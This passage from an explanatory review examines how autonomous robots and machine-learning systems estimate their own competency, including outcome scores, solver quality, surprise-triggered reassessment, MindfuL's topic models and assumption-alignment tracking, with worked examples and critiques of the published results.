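The designer sorts the possible outcomes into classes and numbers them from worst to best. The user chooses the lowest acceptable class, *z\**. With *P(z)* as the share of rollouts in class *z*, the partial moments become sums:

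UPM = Σ (z − z\* + 1) P(z), over z at or above z\*

LPM = Σ (z\* − z) P(z), over z below z\*

The added 1 gives credit to rollouts that only just meet the standard. Suppose the robot in the gearbox workshop simulates ten hours of work and delivers two bins in one rollout, three bins in three rollouts, four bins in four rollouts and five bins in two rollouts. If the person needs at least four bins, UPM is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 and LPM is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the score is 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.23. Without the added 1, the four rollouts that delivered exactly four bins would add nothing to UPM, and the score would be −0.43.

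The width of the classes affects the score, so two designers could report different confidence from identical rollouts. Suppose a robot should finish with at least 40% of its battery, and half the rollouts end at 49% and half at 38%. With classes one percentage point wide, UPM is 5, LPM is 1 and the score is 0.67. With classes ten points wide, each rollout is one step above or below the 40% threshold, and the score is 0.

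### A small surveillance aircraft

In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) applied the generalised version to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft with a 2.6-metre wingspan. The aircraft had 60 seconds to fly within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could. Soldiers can learn to operate small aircraft like this in ten days, so they may not know how one will behave in bad weather.

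The researchers recorded 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random control inputs and used them to train a neural network to predict the aircraft's next state from its current state and action. During a mission, a planner used the network to predict the results of many possible action sequences. It chose the sequence with the highest reward, carried out its first action and planned again a second later. To assess the aircraft, the researchers ran 25 complete missions in a flight simulator in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres a second.

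| Outcome, mean (standard deviation) | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

They converted scores into five labels: very bad, bad, fair, good and very good. "Fair" covers scores from about −0.2 to 0.2, and "very good" starts above 0.5. The aircraft would report very good confidence in visiting at least three targets in calm air, and fair confidence in the wind. Its confidence in visiting four targets would be very bad in both conditions. Its confidence in finishing with at least 40% of its battery would be very good in calm air and very bad in the wind.

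These labels can mislead. Conlon and colleagues define "very good" as high certainty of success and "fair" as an even chance. But if the calm-air battery levels followed a bell curve with the mean and spread in the table, only about 70% of flights would finish with at least 40% battery. The invented truck also succeeded in 70% of its rollouts, but its score of −0.10 would be labeled "fair". The labels differ because the truck's failures are much worse relative to its successes than the flights' failures are.

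The reported score for reaching the first target within any time limit over 20 seconds is also 1.0 in both conditions. A score of exactly 1.0 requires every rollout to succeed, yet in the wind some rollouts reached their first target only in the last few seconds. If 24 rollouts took 14 seconds and one took 57, the score for a 20-second limit would be 0.64, which still counts as "very good" even though a serious failure is possible.

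Even a perfect score is uncertain when it comes from a small number of rollouts. The aircraft visited three targets in all 25 calm-air rollouts, but a system that fails up to about 11% of the time could plausibly produce 25 successes in a row. The scores responded sensibly to wind, but the study did not compare them with the results of separate missions, so it doesn't show how well calibrated they are.

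### Estimating solver quality

A low outcome score doesn't show whether the task is too hard or the policy is bad. Israelsen and colleagues ran the truck on the easiest of their three road networks with a policy from a solver that had stopped too early. Every rollout ended with a negative reward, so the outcome score was −1. The forecast was right for that policy, but a dispatcher might have concluded that the roads were too dangerous, when the solver only needed more time to plan.

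Israelsen and colleagues assess the truck's everyday solver by comparing it with a "trusted" solver that has more computing time or memory. Ideally, they would compare the truck's policy with the best possible one, but if the truck had that policy, it would already be using it. The trusted solver doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough to serve as a standard.

The designers run the trusted solver in advance on a set of training tasks and record the rewards, because running it before every delivery would defeat the purpose of having a fast solver. They train a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the average and spread of the trusted solver's rewards from features of the task, such as the number of intersections. For the truck, they trained the surrogate on 341 randomly generated road networks. Before a new delivery, the truck simulates its own policy and compares the rewards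 with the surrogate's prediction.

The comparison uses the Hellinger distance *H*, which measures how little two distributions overlap. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all:

H² = 1 − ∫ √(p(r) q(r)) dr

Here *p* and *q* are the two solvers' reward distributions. The distance doesn't show which solver is better, or whether the gap matters on the scale of the task. The score therefore adds a sign and a scaling factor:

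m = ± H × √(|μ꜀ − μₜ| / (r_H − r_L))

Solver quality = 2 / (1 + e^(−5m))

μ꜀ and μₜ are the average rewards of the everyday and trusted solvers, and r_H and r_L are the highest and lowest rewards in the training data. The sign is positive if the everyday solver has the higher average. A score of 1 means that the solvers are equally good, 0 that the everyday solver is far worse and 2 that it is far better. (The formula in the paper reverses the sign and divides *m* by 5 instead of multiplying, which does not fit the paper's own worked values.)

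Suppose the trusted solver averages 600 and the everyday solver 400, each with a standard deviation of 200, and the training rewards span 4,000 points. If both distributions are bell curves, *H* is 0.34, *m* is −0.077 and the solver quality is 0.81.

Israelsen and colleagues tested the score by varying how many steps ahead the tree search looked, simulating both solvers directly instead of using the surrogate. On a network of 13 intersections, searches of six to ten steps were about as good as the trusted nine-step search. On a network of 45 intersections, where the trusted search looked 25 steps ahead, searches of seven and ten steps scored only 0.37 and 0.43. A solver that is good enough for a small town may therefore be inadequate for a larger one, and the truck can report this before it leaves.

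Searching more steps ahead did not always improve the score. On the larger network, a one-step search scored 0.83, better than any search of four to 19 steps. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the intermediate searches went far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate, but not far enough to find a way past the gang. A 28-step search scored 1.08, better than the trusted solver.

### When the model is wrong

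The main objection to all these forecasts is that the rollouts come from the system's own model. Suppose the model assumes the gang always chases the truck, and the truck reaches its destination in 95% of rollouts. If the gang has started waiting at a bridge the truck must cross, the real success rate may be 50%. Running 10,000 rollouts instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 95%. The solver quality score would not reveal the problem either, because both solvers plan with the same model.

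Israelsen and colleagues accept this point and compare it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. They argue that the factors offer some protection, since a low score for model validity would cast doubt on a high outcome score. But that protection depends on evidence about the model, such as records of earlier trips that a truck can use to test its transition probabilities. The truck has no such records on its first trip through a new town.

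The forecasts also need checking against real results. According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme asked its contractors for measures of whether an assessment covers all the influences on competency, whether it gets the effect of each one right, whether it predicts the level of competency accurately, and whether the system then maintains that level. Brier scores measure the accuracy of the predictions, but testing the forecasts in the simulator that produced them can't show whether the simulator is right.

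### Reassessing when observations are surprising

Once the task starts, the robot's observations give it new evidence about its model, and its forecast may go out of date. Repeating the rollouts at every step would keep the forecast current but could take too much computing time. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a method that repeats them only when an observation differs from the model's prediction.

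Before the task, the robot runs rollouts, reports its confidence and stores the predicted distribution of states for every time step. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction for that time step. If the two differ enough, it runs new rollouts from its current state, reports the new confidence and replaces the stored predictions.

The test uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of all events that are less likely under the model than the one observed. It ranges from 0 for the most surprising observations to 1 for the least. Conlon and colleagues calculate it for each variable they monitor, and reassess if the lowest value falls below 0.05.

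Suppose the model gives a robot a 70% chance of seeing two craters, a 20% chance of three, a 7% chance of one and a 3% chance of four. If it sees three, the less likely counts are one and four, so the index is 0.10 and the robot keeps its forecast. If it sees six, the index is 0 and it reassesses. If it sees one, only four is less likely, so the index is 0.03 and it also reassesses. An ordinary p-value would include the 7% probability of the observation itself, giving 0.10 and no reassessment. This difference matters for counts but disappears for continuous measurements such as position.

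A correct model will still produce some surprises. For a continuous measurement, the index falls below 0.05 once in 20 checks on average. A robot that monitors two independent measurements over 60 steps would therefore run about six unnecessary reassessments. These waste time but should not change the forecast much.

### The simulated delivery experiment

Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to deliver supplies to one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and too many hits ended the delivery. Dust zones, usually near craters, made its movements less predictable. The robot could see obstacles up to ten squares away and tracked how many craters and how many dust zones were in view. It had learned to reach each goal on an empty grid, not to avoid obstacles, so it could protect itself only by choosing a better goal.

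The researchers compared a robot that picked a goal at random, one that assessed the three goals once at the start, and one that reassessed them after a surprise. Each attempted 100 deliveries with fixed obstacles and 100 in which the obstacles moved at the tenth step without the robot's knowledge.

With fixed obstacles, both kinds of assessment led to significantly more deliveries than random choice and did not differ significantly from each other. When the obstacles moved, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than the other two. The reported statistics (F = 43.5 with fixed obstacles and 44.1 with moving ones) imply that the choice of method explained about 23% of the variation in outcomes in both cases.

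In another test, the robot had a single goal while the researchers added or removed obstacles at steps 10 and 30. Over 100 runs of each sequence, its confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. A supervisor could therefore use its confidence reports to decide when to give the robot more freedom and when to take over.

The experiment favoured the method because the robot's model used the same rules of movement as the simulated world. The model's only error was an out-of-date list of obstacles, and the robot could see the new ones as it approached. The comparison also let only the reassessing robot change its goal. Comparing it with a robot that reassessed at fixed intervals would have better tested whether the surprise index triggers reassessment at the right moments.

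### Choosing how much surprise to tolerate

The 2024 follow-up used a wheeled robot that had to cross a 4-by-10-metre space. The researchers simulated three conditions, with 20 runs of each, and later used sandbags and a cardboard box to set up similar conditions for a real robot. In simulation, the surprise index averaged 0.88 when the robot's model included a rough patch on the route, 0.16 when the model left out the patch, and 0.08 when it left out a wall across the route.

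The index clearly separated a good model from a bad one, but 0.88 is higher than a well-calibrated model should produce. If the predicted spread of positions matched the real spread, the index for a single coordinate would average 0.5, and the lowest index among several coordinates would average less. The high value suggests the model predicted a wider spread than the robot's movements had, which makes small errors harder to detect.

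Conlon and colleagues then tried seven thresholds from 0 to 1 on a route with both obstacles. At 0 the robot never reassessed, and at 1 it reassessed almost constantly. Higher thresholds brought its confidence closer to what it would have reported by reassessing at every step (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75), but they also required more computing time (a correlation of 0.86). Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, while each reassessment, with ten rollouts, took about 46 seconds.

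In these runs, the researchers did not let the standard deviation of the predicted positions fall below one metre. This stops an overconfident model from flagging every small deviation as surprising. At a threshold of 0.1, it also means that the robot must be more than 1.6 metres from its expected position along one axis to trigger a reassessment, a large error in a space four metres wide. The researchers judged accuracy against the robot's own assessment at every step, so the experiment measured how well the trigger saves computing time, not how often the forecasts came true.

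### What the trigger misses

A robot can detect departures from its predictions only in the variables it monitors. The delivery robot counted craters and dust zones, so a failing motor would not have triggered a reassessment unless it affected those counts. Checking each variable separately can also miss an impossible combination of values. If a robot's two possible routes lead north-east and south-west, a position to the north-west may look normal on each axis even though neither route goes there.

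A robot can also detect a surprise without knowing what is wrong with its model. If it sees a new crater, it can add the crater before running more rollouts. But suppose a slippery floor halves the speed of a robot that has 60 seconds to travel 20 metres and expects to move at half a metre a second. After 20 seconds it has covered 5 metres instead of 10. If it reassesses without changing its model, it will predict another 30 seconds for the remaining 15 metres and report that it will arrive on time. At its real speed it needs another 60 seconds. In their threshold tests, Conlon and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the robot a sensor that could detect the rough patch and add it to the model.

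A surprise can come too late for a system to reassess its ability before the mission ends. The ground robot could stop for 46 seconds to reassess, and the researchers did not count that time against its 60-second limit. But a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, and in the aircraft study, a set of rollouts took about 47 seconds, which was most of the mission. Conlon and colleagues mention earlier work on reusing old rollouts to save time, but point out that those rollouts could be invalid if conditions change.

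All of these methods also need a model that can predict the whole task, which many learned systems don't have. For example, a policy trained by model-free reinforcement learning learns which actions lead to high rewards without learning to predict what will happen next. Israelsen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their framework, because such a system has no rollouts to calculate its confidence from.

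## Learning the conditions under which a trained system works

Designers can record how well a neural network finds obstacles in thousands of past camera images, even though the network has no model of the world to simulate. If they can also identify the conditions in which it did well or badly, the system can predict its proficiency from the conditions around it. DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme addressed this problem. A trained system may do well in conditions like those of its training, but it can't report which conditions those are, how completely its training covered the task or how likely it is to succeed on a given occasion. DARPA wanted systems to handle both the conditions they discover themselves and those a user names in advance.

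BAE Systems, one of the contractors, built a system called MindfuL that does this for an obstacle detector. Planer and Sierchio (2022) report its results in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*. Allen (2021), who led an earlier version, explains its design in *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems*.

### How MindfuL represents conditions

The detector is a modified AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Planer and Sierchio trained it to estimate the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car, which had to manoeuvre if an obstacle was within 8 metres. They generated 80,000 simulator images in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. In Allen's version, the network only detected whether an obstacle within 6 metres blocked the way ahead.

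MindfuL describes each image with a topic model, a method for sorting documents by subject. In a newspaper, "goal", "referee" and "league" tend to occur in the same articles, so a topic model groups them together even though nobody has labelled them as football terms. MindfuL treats an image as a document and small visual features as its words. It records roughly where each feature lies, then groups features that tend to occur together into topics. One image might be 70% topic 1, 20% topic 2 and 10% topic 3, and MindfuL uses these proportions to describe the conditions.

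Nobody has to choose the number of topics, because MindfuL uses a hierarchical Dirichlet process, which adds topics as the data require. Suppose the process has sorted *i* − 1 features and *n*ₖ of them are in topic *k*. Before it considers what the next feature looks like, it gives these probabilities:

P(joins topic *k*) = nₖ / (α + i − 1)

P(starts a new topic) = α / (α + i − 1)

With α set to 1 and 100 features already sorted, the next feature has a 59% chance of joining a topic that holds 60 of them and a 1% chance of starting a new topic. A higher α produces more topics. After training, the designers freeze the topics so topic 3 means the same thing in every later image.

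To recognise conditions, MindfuL compares the topic proportions of the current image, *P*, with those of each stored image, *Q*. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical proportions and grows as they differ:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

For the image with proportions of 70%, 20% and 10%, a stored image with 60%, 30% and 10% has a divergence of 0.03 (using natural logarithms), and one with 10%, 10% and 80% has a divergence of 1.29. MindfuL counts the stored images that are similar enough and reports the count as a measure of familiarity. In one of Allen's examples, it found 8,312 similar training images and described the situation as familiar.

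Her team also simulated a camera falling out of its housing. The number of similar images dropped from about 10,000 to about 200, so the system can detect a faulty sensor as well as a new place. The count alone doesn't show which has happened.

### From conditions to expected performance

Allen's team recorded whether the detector was right about each training image, then trained a second network to predict this from the topic proportions. On the training images, the detector was right 96% of the time, and the second network's predictions were right 98.8% of the time. The detector made 2,083 mistakes on these images, and the second network must have predicted about 1,500 or more of them to reach that accuracy.

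The results were much worse on new images, which included obstacles the detector had not seen before. The detector was right 69% of the time, and the second network predicted the detector's performance correctly 68% of the time. Allen compares this with 50% for guessing, but a predictor that always answered "correct" would have scored 69%.

The predictor could still have been useful with an accuracy of 68%. Suppose the detector gets 69 of 100 images right. A predictor that flags 20 of the 31 mistakes and 21 of the 69 correct answers is also 68% accurate. An operator could use those flags, because about half of them mark real mistakes, while the detector is wrong on only 31% of all images. The AUC would show whether the predictor separated mistakes from correct answers, but Allen reports only its accuracy.

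The gap between 96% and 69% also matters for MindfuL's memory, because Planer and Sierchio measured the network's competency on its training images, where a network usually does better than on new ones. A system that stores those results may overstate its competency even in familiar weather. Measuring competency on the 40,000 images left out of training could have reduced this problem.

MindfuL predicts how the network will process an image, as well as whether the network will be right. Allen's team took the outputs of 4,096 units near the end of the network and sorted the patterns into 11 groups, which they call strategies. They could interpret nine of these, for example as night scenes or red objects. From the topic proportions alone, MindfuL predicted which strategy the network used 64% of the time. Planer and Sierchio use the strategies as a further check. If the network normally uses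 strategy 1 in the dark but now uses strategy 8, which it has previously used only in sunshine, it is probably processing the image inappropriately.

### Checking an operator's requirement

An operator can set a requirement such as "when sunny, 99% of obstacles must be detected in time to avoid them". As Planer and Sierchio describe it, MindfuL first recognises from the topics that it is sunny, then estimates how likely the network is to misjudge a close obstacle as far enough away for the car to continue on its path. If that likelihood is too high, MindfuL suggests an alternative to the operator or the driving system.

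Planer and Sierchio write that MindfuL acts when the likelihood of failure exceeds 99%. This doesn't fit their example of a car that must detect 99% of obstacles, because MindfuL wouldn't act even if the car missed half of them. To enforce 99% detection, it would have to act once the chance of a miss exceeded 1%, so the published figure may be a mistake.

They also don't specify the alternative. According to *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (Avionics International, 2020), MindfuL can recommend manual override. *Could this software help users trust machine learning decisions* (Strout, 2020) gives a sample statement in which the system reports having navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80% accuracy, and recommends an override. Allen imagines an analyst searching 1,000 images for aircraft. MindfuL passes her 100 unfamiliar images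 and ten on which it predicts poor performance, and the machine processes the other 890.

A network can meet a requirement set for all sunny weather and still be dangerous in some sunny conditions. Suppose it detects 99.9% of cars but only 91% of pale walls in glare, and the obstacles are nine-tenths cars and one-tenth such walls. It then detects 99% of obstacles overall, which meets the requirement, but misses about one wall in eleven. MindfuL can avoid this problem by estimating performance for each image from its full mix of topics instead of using one average for "sunny".

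Planer and Sierchio's results show how much such detail can matter. They use four measures, and report results for three:

| Measure | What it assesses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the system identifies the conditions that control competency | Over 95% |
| Correctness | How often it predicts the right strategy | 90% for a single strategy; 100% for a distribution of likely strategies |
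| Fidelity | How often performance falls in the predicted band | 80% with a summary of a few combinations of conditions; 99% with the full topics |
| Reliability | How often the network meets the operator's requirements | None reported |

The human-readable summary was therefore less accurate than the mix of topics, which a person couldn't read. The strategy figures need more caution, since a forecast that allows for several strategies is easier to get right than one that names a single strategy. Planer and Sierchio don't state which images they used for these tests or explain how they turned the Brier score, whose best value is 0, into a fidelity percentage. The missing reliability figure would show whether MindfuL's suggestions made the car safer.

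### Finding conditions in a game-playing agent

SRI International, another contractor, looked for conditions in a trained agent's behaviour instead of in its camera images. In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to destroy an enemy command centre in the video game StarCraft II. The agent succeeded in 36% of 1,000 test battles with random starting conditions, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%.

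At every step, the researchers calculated five quantities from the agent's networks and rewards. One was value, the agent's own estimate of how much reward it would still collect. Another was confidence, which depends on how evenly the agent spreads probability over its possible orders:

Confidence = 1 − 2J

*J* is the entropy of those probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The agent's confidence ranges from 1, when it is certain of one order, to −1, when it gives every order the same probability. The other three quantities measure whether the value is rising, whether rewards differ from what the agent expected, and how much it prefers its best order to the next best.

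The researchers grouped the battles by how these quantities changed over time, using a method that can align battles of different lengths. The grouping algorithm had no information about the units or the result, yet its seven groups reflected both. The main split was by which of two types of infantry the battle began with. The agent's value estimates were highest in the two groups where it captured attack aircraft, which could fly over obstacles and which the command centre's defenders couldn't shoot down. In three groups it acquired tanks but mostly let them wander, and its average confidence in those groups was below zero.

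An operator could learn from this that the agent needs aircraft and hasn't learned to use tanks. But she shouldn't read its confidence as a chance of success, because it averaged 0.36 in the main group that won with aircraft and 0.31 in a group where the infantry often died while attacking a secondary target. A person had to examine the battles in each group to find what they had in common. Sequeira and colleagues did not test whether operators make better decisions with this information.

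### Asking a person about unfamiliar places

MindfuL needs thousands of images with known results before it can estimate anything. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes a Dutch robot that starts with no record and asks a person instead. At each place, the robot first determines whether the surroundings are familiar. If they aren't, it asks the person whether it is competent there and stores the answer. If they are, it uses the answer stored for the most similar earlier place.

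A small neural network converts each camera image into a list of numbers. The robot measures the distance *D* between the current list and the nearest stored one, and calculates:

P(known) = exp(−D² / S²)

Burghouts and colleagues used a large public collection of photographs of places to choose *S* so that an average photograph and its closest match get a probability of 0.5. A place at half the distance between those two photographs gets 0.84, and one at twice the distance gets 0.06. The designers set the threshold above which the robot counts a place as known. The robot's competence score then runs from 0 to 1 if the person called it competent at the most similar place, or from 0 to −1 if she called it incompetent.

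Burghouts and colleagues demonstrated the method on images that a robot had recorded in an office building. The task was to find people. In the first corridor the robot asked for feedback, and a person confirmed that it could detect people there. It recognised the other corridors without asking. When it entered a laboratory it asked again, and the person answered that the robot was not competent there. On a second trip along the same route it needed no help. They report no success rates, and the second trip tested the robot's memory more than its ability to judge new places.

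Their robot can determine earlier than MindfuL when to ask for help, but it learns much less from each answer. A single verdict of "competent" doesn't show whether the robot finds 80% or 99% of the people in corridors. Its score measures how similar two places look, so an identical corridor would score 1 at either success rate.

The researchers also propose a version for designers who already know some of the robot's limits. A designer might give the robot the statement "not competent in nature environments". When the robot sees a park, it combines how much the scene looks like a forest with how closely the word "forest" relates to "nature", and estimates a probability of about 0.5 that it is incompetent there. The robot can therefore use a warning about a type of place it has never visited.

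*BaRe-Mem* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, but estimates accuracy instead of storing a single verdict. A central model uses verified feedback on past questions to estimate how often it is right on its own, and compares this with the expected benefit of consulting other agents. For Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, the estimate broadly followed actual accuracy through a stream of questions. Like the Dutch robot, the system depends on somebody checking its answers.

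### Conditions nobody named

A system that learns which conditions affect its performance may find important ones that its designers never considered, but it may not be able to explain them. *Assigning semantic meaning to machine derived competency controlling topics* (Babko-Malaya, Planer and Li, 2023) acknowledges that MindfuL's topics don't map directly onto human concepts, which limits their use as explanations. A report that topic 3 is strong and performance will be poor may be enough for a driver to take over. But it doesn't help her decide before a trip whether to take the car, because she can't tell from a weather forecast whether topic 3 will be strong.

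Allen's team named topics using AlexNet's own labels, which linked one topic to "volcano" because it was strong in simulated scenes with lava on the ground. People also spent about 4.5 hours labelling images with conditions an expert thought might matter, such as "dark", "shadow" and "building close". Naming helps with conditions that somebody has a word for, but a topic might equally represent a mixture of texture and position that nobody would recognise.

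Conditions missing from the training data are harder to handle. Once the designers have frozen the topics, MindfuL has to describe every new scene as a mixture of those topics. A fallen camera produces a very unusual mixture, but a new kind of obstacle with familiar edges and textures might not. Some conditions don't appear in the images. Black ice can look like a wet road, so a system that compares only camera images could report thousands of similar past cases even when the car is about to slide.

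### Combinations too rare to estimate

DARPA's example of two self-driving cars on a rainy night assumes that each car has a record for rain and darkness together. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations. If Planer and Sierchio's 40,000 training images were spread evenly, each combination would have about 39, but real data would be far less even.

Thirty-nine images are too few to check a demanding requirement. To be 95% confident that a network detects at least 99% of obstacles in a particular combination of conditions, an evaluator needs to see it detect 299 independent obstacles without a miss. Rejecting a bad system takes much less evidence. If a system is 80% accurate over 100 runs in rain, as in Strout's example, its true accuracy is unlikely to be above about 87%, so it can safely report that it doesn't meet a 99% requirement.

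A model can estimate how often a system fails in a rare combination of conditions from how often it fails in each one, but only by assuming how the conditions interact. Suppose a network misses 1% of obstacles on a dry day, 3% on a dry night and 4% on a rainy day. A model that adds the effects of darkness and rain will predict that the network misses 6% on a rainy night. But if headlights reflect off the wet road, the network could miss 30%. Allen's robot drove roughly the same route through ten simulated environments, each with a different property such as snow, rain or night. Runs like these can show the effect of each property separately, but not what happens when two occur together.

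### Conditions that cause failure

MindfuL uses a method called SHAP to calculate how much each topic contributed to a prediction of performance. SHAP explains the prediction, but a topic that contributed to it may not have caused the detector's mistakes. If most of the night scenes in the training data also contain low walls, and the detector performs poorly with low walls, darkness will predict failure even if the detector works well in the dark.

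For example, Burghouts and colleagues explain that the Dutch robot failed in the laboratory because chairs and desks hid people, and because people were sitting instead of standing. The robot stored only the appearance of the room, so it would predict failure in a similar laboratory where everyone was standing in plain view, and success in a familiar corridor where people were sitting behind boxes.

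A correlation is enough for a warning as long as the conditions keep occurring together, but it doesn't reliably show what to change. In another of Allen's experiments, an agent chased a moving target in a simulated game and won every game in which it used a "head-on" strategy. Many of those games began with the target in a favourable position. The starting position may have produced both the strategy and the win, so telling the agent to approach head-on when it starts behind a faster target wouldn't necessarily help.

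Researchers can separate causes from correlations by changing one condition and keeping the rest the same. Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes a DARPA project in which researchers trained an agent on normal and slippery surfaces in a simple simulated world. The agent took the shortest path on the normal surface and kept well away from obstacles on the slippery one. Because the team controlled the surface, they could reasonably attribute the change in behaviour to it. They planned to use causal models to produce statements about the agent's competency, but the company gives no measured results.

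Researchers could make a similar comparison using Allen's ten simulated environments. The robot followed roughly the same path in each, so they could compare the detector's mistakes at the same spot in different weather. Allen used the runs to check that the topics behaved consistently.

Outside a simulator, researchers often can't change the weather or rearrange a room, so they have to infer causes from records. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI tool helps federal agencies detect AI bias and build trust* describes AIR, a tool that tests whether patterns in a classifier's data reflect cause and effect. This analysis still depends on what people recorded. If the records of the Dutch robot's failures list the type of room but not whether people were sitting or standing, researchers can't use them to show that posture was part of the problem.

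## Checking whether the robot's assumptions still hold

Records of a robot's past performance can leave out a condition that affects whether it succeeds, but designers also know what they assumed when they wrote its algorithms. For example, a mapping algorithm may need sharp camera images, and a controller may work only if the robot drives straight. In assumption-alignment tracking, the robot keeps checking whether such assumptions hold and uses the results to predict whether it will finish its task on time.

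Gautam, Whiting and colleagues introduced the method in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, and *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* develops it in full. Other researchers had suggested that a robot's performance depends on the complexity of its surroundings, but nobody has a reliable way to quantify that effect. Checking assumptions avoids the need to quantify it. A robot may work well in clutter that its designers expected, while a single pane of glass can make a robot fail if it relies on its mapper to detect every obstacle.

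### What the checkers test

The main example is a simulated robot that has to drive through a maze to its charger within a time limit, using an overhead camera. It has three generators, or decision-making algorithms.

| Generator | Some of its assumptions | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Camera images are current, clear and undistorted; only the robot is blue and only the charger is red; every obstacle is visible | A consistent map |
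| Planner | Nothing moves except the robot; the robot has the expected size; the algorithm can find a path within 1,500 iterations | A path whose length stays consistent |
| Controller | The motors respond; the robot turns and drives at the expected speeds; it moves straight when it should | Movements that match the commands |

The designers write an alignment checker for each assumption, a small program that tests whether the assumption currently holds. The navigation robot has 23 of them. Some tests are indirect. *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot* (Cao, Crandall and colleagues, 2023) describes a checker for camera noise that measures how much the map of obstacles has changed over the last few images. A clear view of fixed walls should produce the same map each time. However, a moving obstacle would also change the map, so it could set off the checker even if the camera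 were perfect.

The robot can run some checkers before it moves, such as those that test whether the charger is visible. It can't test whether it drives straight until it has started driving. The designers left out a checker for the camera's position because it would have been too hard to write.

Since designers can miss an assumption or be unable to test one, the robot also has progress checkers, which measure how far the task has advanced. The navigation robot's two checkers measure its average speed so far and the share of the distance to the charger that it has covered. Both will show a delay whatever the cause, but only after the robot has lost time.

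### From checks to a probability of success

A single reading from an alignment checker may be a false alarm, so the robot smooths each checker's output over time:

f(t) = λ f(t − 1) + (1 − λ) v(t)

Here *v(t)* is the checker's output at time *t*, *f(t)* is the smoothed value, and λ sets how much weight past values get. The researchers used λ = 0.3. Suppose a checker gives 1 when its assumption holds and 0 when it fails. If the assumption has held for a long time and then fails, the smoothed value drops from 1 to 0.3 at the next reading and to 0.09 at the one after. If the first 0 was a false alarm and the next reading is 1, the smoothed value recovers to 0.79. The progress checkers' outputs already summarise the whole run, so the robot doesn't smooth them.

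The robot then searches its records for past moments at which the checkers gave similar values. It measures the distance between the current moment and a stored one as a weighted sum of differences:

d = Σ Dₙ |fₙ − gₙ|

*fₙ* is the current value of checker *n*, *gₙ* is its value at the stored moment, and *Dₙ* is the checker's weight. For the navigation robot, the weights are 1 for each alignment checker, 2 for average speed, and 3 for the share of distance covered. If two moments differ completely on two alignment checkers and agree on everything else, they are 2 apart.

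Each stored moment comes with a scaling coefficient, which shows how much longer the rest of that run took than the planner had estimated:

η = (T − t) / R

*T* is the total length of the past run, *t* is when the stored moment occurred, and *R* is the planner's estimate at that moment of the time remaining. If a run took 200 seconds, and after 50 seconds the planner estimated that 75 remained, the coefficient is (200 − 50) / 75 = 2.

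The planner's time estimate assumes that nothing is wrong. For the navigation robot, it allows four seconds to turn towards each straight segment of the path, plus 1.2 times the time needed to drive the path at top speed. The estimate for a path with ten segments and 50 seconds of driving at top speed is therefore 4 × 10 + 1.2 × 50 = 100 seconds.

For each of the most similar past moments, called neighbours, the robot predicts how long the whole task will take by adding the time elapsed to the scaled estimate of the time remaining:

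Predicted total = t + R × η

Suppose the robot has been driving for 60 seconds, the planner estimates another 100, and the limit is 220. The robot finds three neighbours:

| Distance | Weight | Scaling coefficient | Predicted total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 160 s | Yes |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 210 s | Yes |
| 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 360 s | No |

Closer neighbours get more weight. In the navigation task, a neighbour at distance d has a raw weight of max(0, 5 − d) + 0.5, which gives 5, 3 and 2 here. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives the weights in the table. The probability of success is the total weight of the neighbours that predict an arrival within the limit, which is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

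The weighted average of the three predictions is 215 seconds, just inside the limit. A robot that reported only this average would omit the one-in-five chance of arriving more than two minutes late. The probability also depends on the limit the user chooses. If the limit were 200 seconds instead of 220, the second neighbour would also predict failure and the probability would fall to 0.5.

The first version of the method used 15 neighbours and scaled the whole predicted time, including the part that had already passed. The later version scales only the time remaining, which makes more sense because the elapsed time is already known.

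### Three case studies

The researchers tested the method on two simulated robots and a real one. For each robot, they trained the method on one set of runs and tested it on another.

| | Navigation | Grid maze | Arranging blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Simulated, with an overhead camera | Simulated, senses only the cells around it | Sawyer arm, with a camera on the ceiling |
| Problems introduced | A camera fault combined with a wheel fault | Wrong beliefs about walls, actions, movement or rewards | Altered camera settings |
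| Training runs | 82, in two mazes | 1,650, with at most one wrong belief | 30, of which 10 were normal |
| Test runs | 82, in two other mazes | 1,500, with two wrong beliefs | 30, of which 10 were normal |

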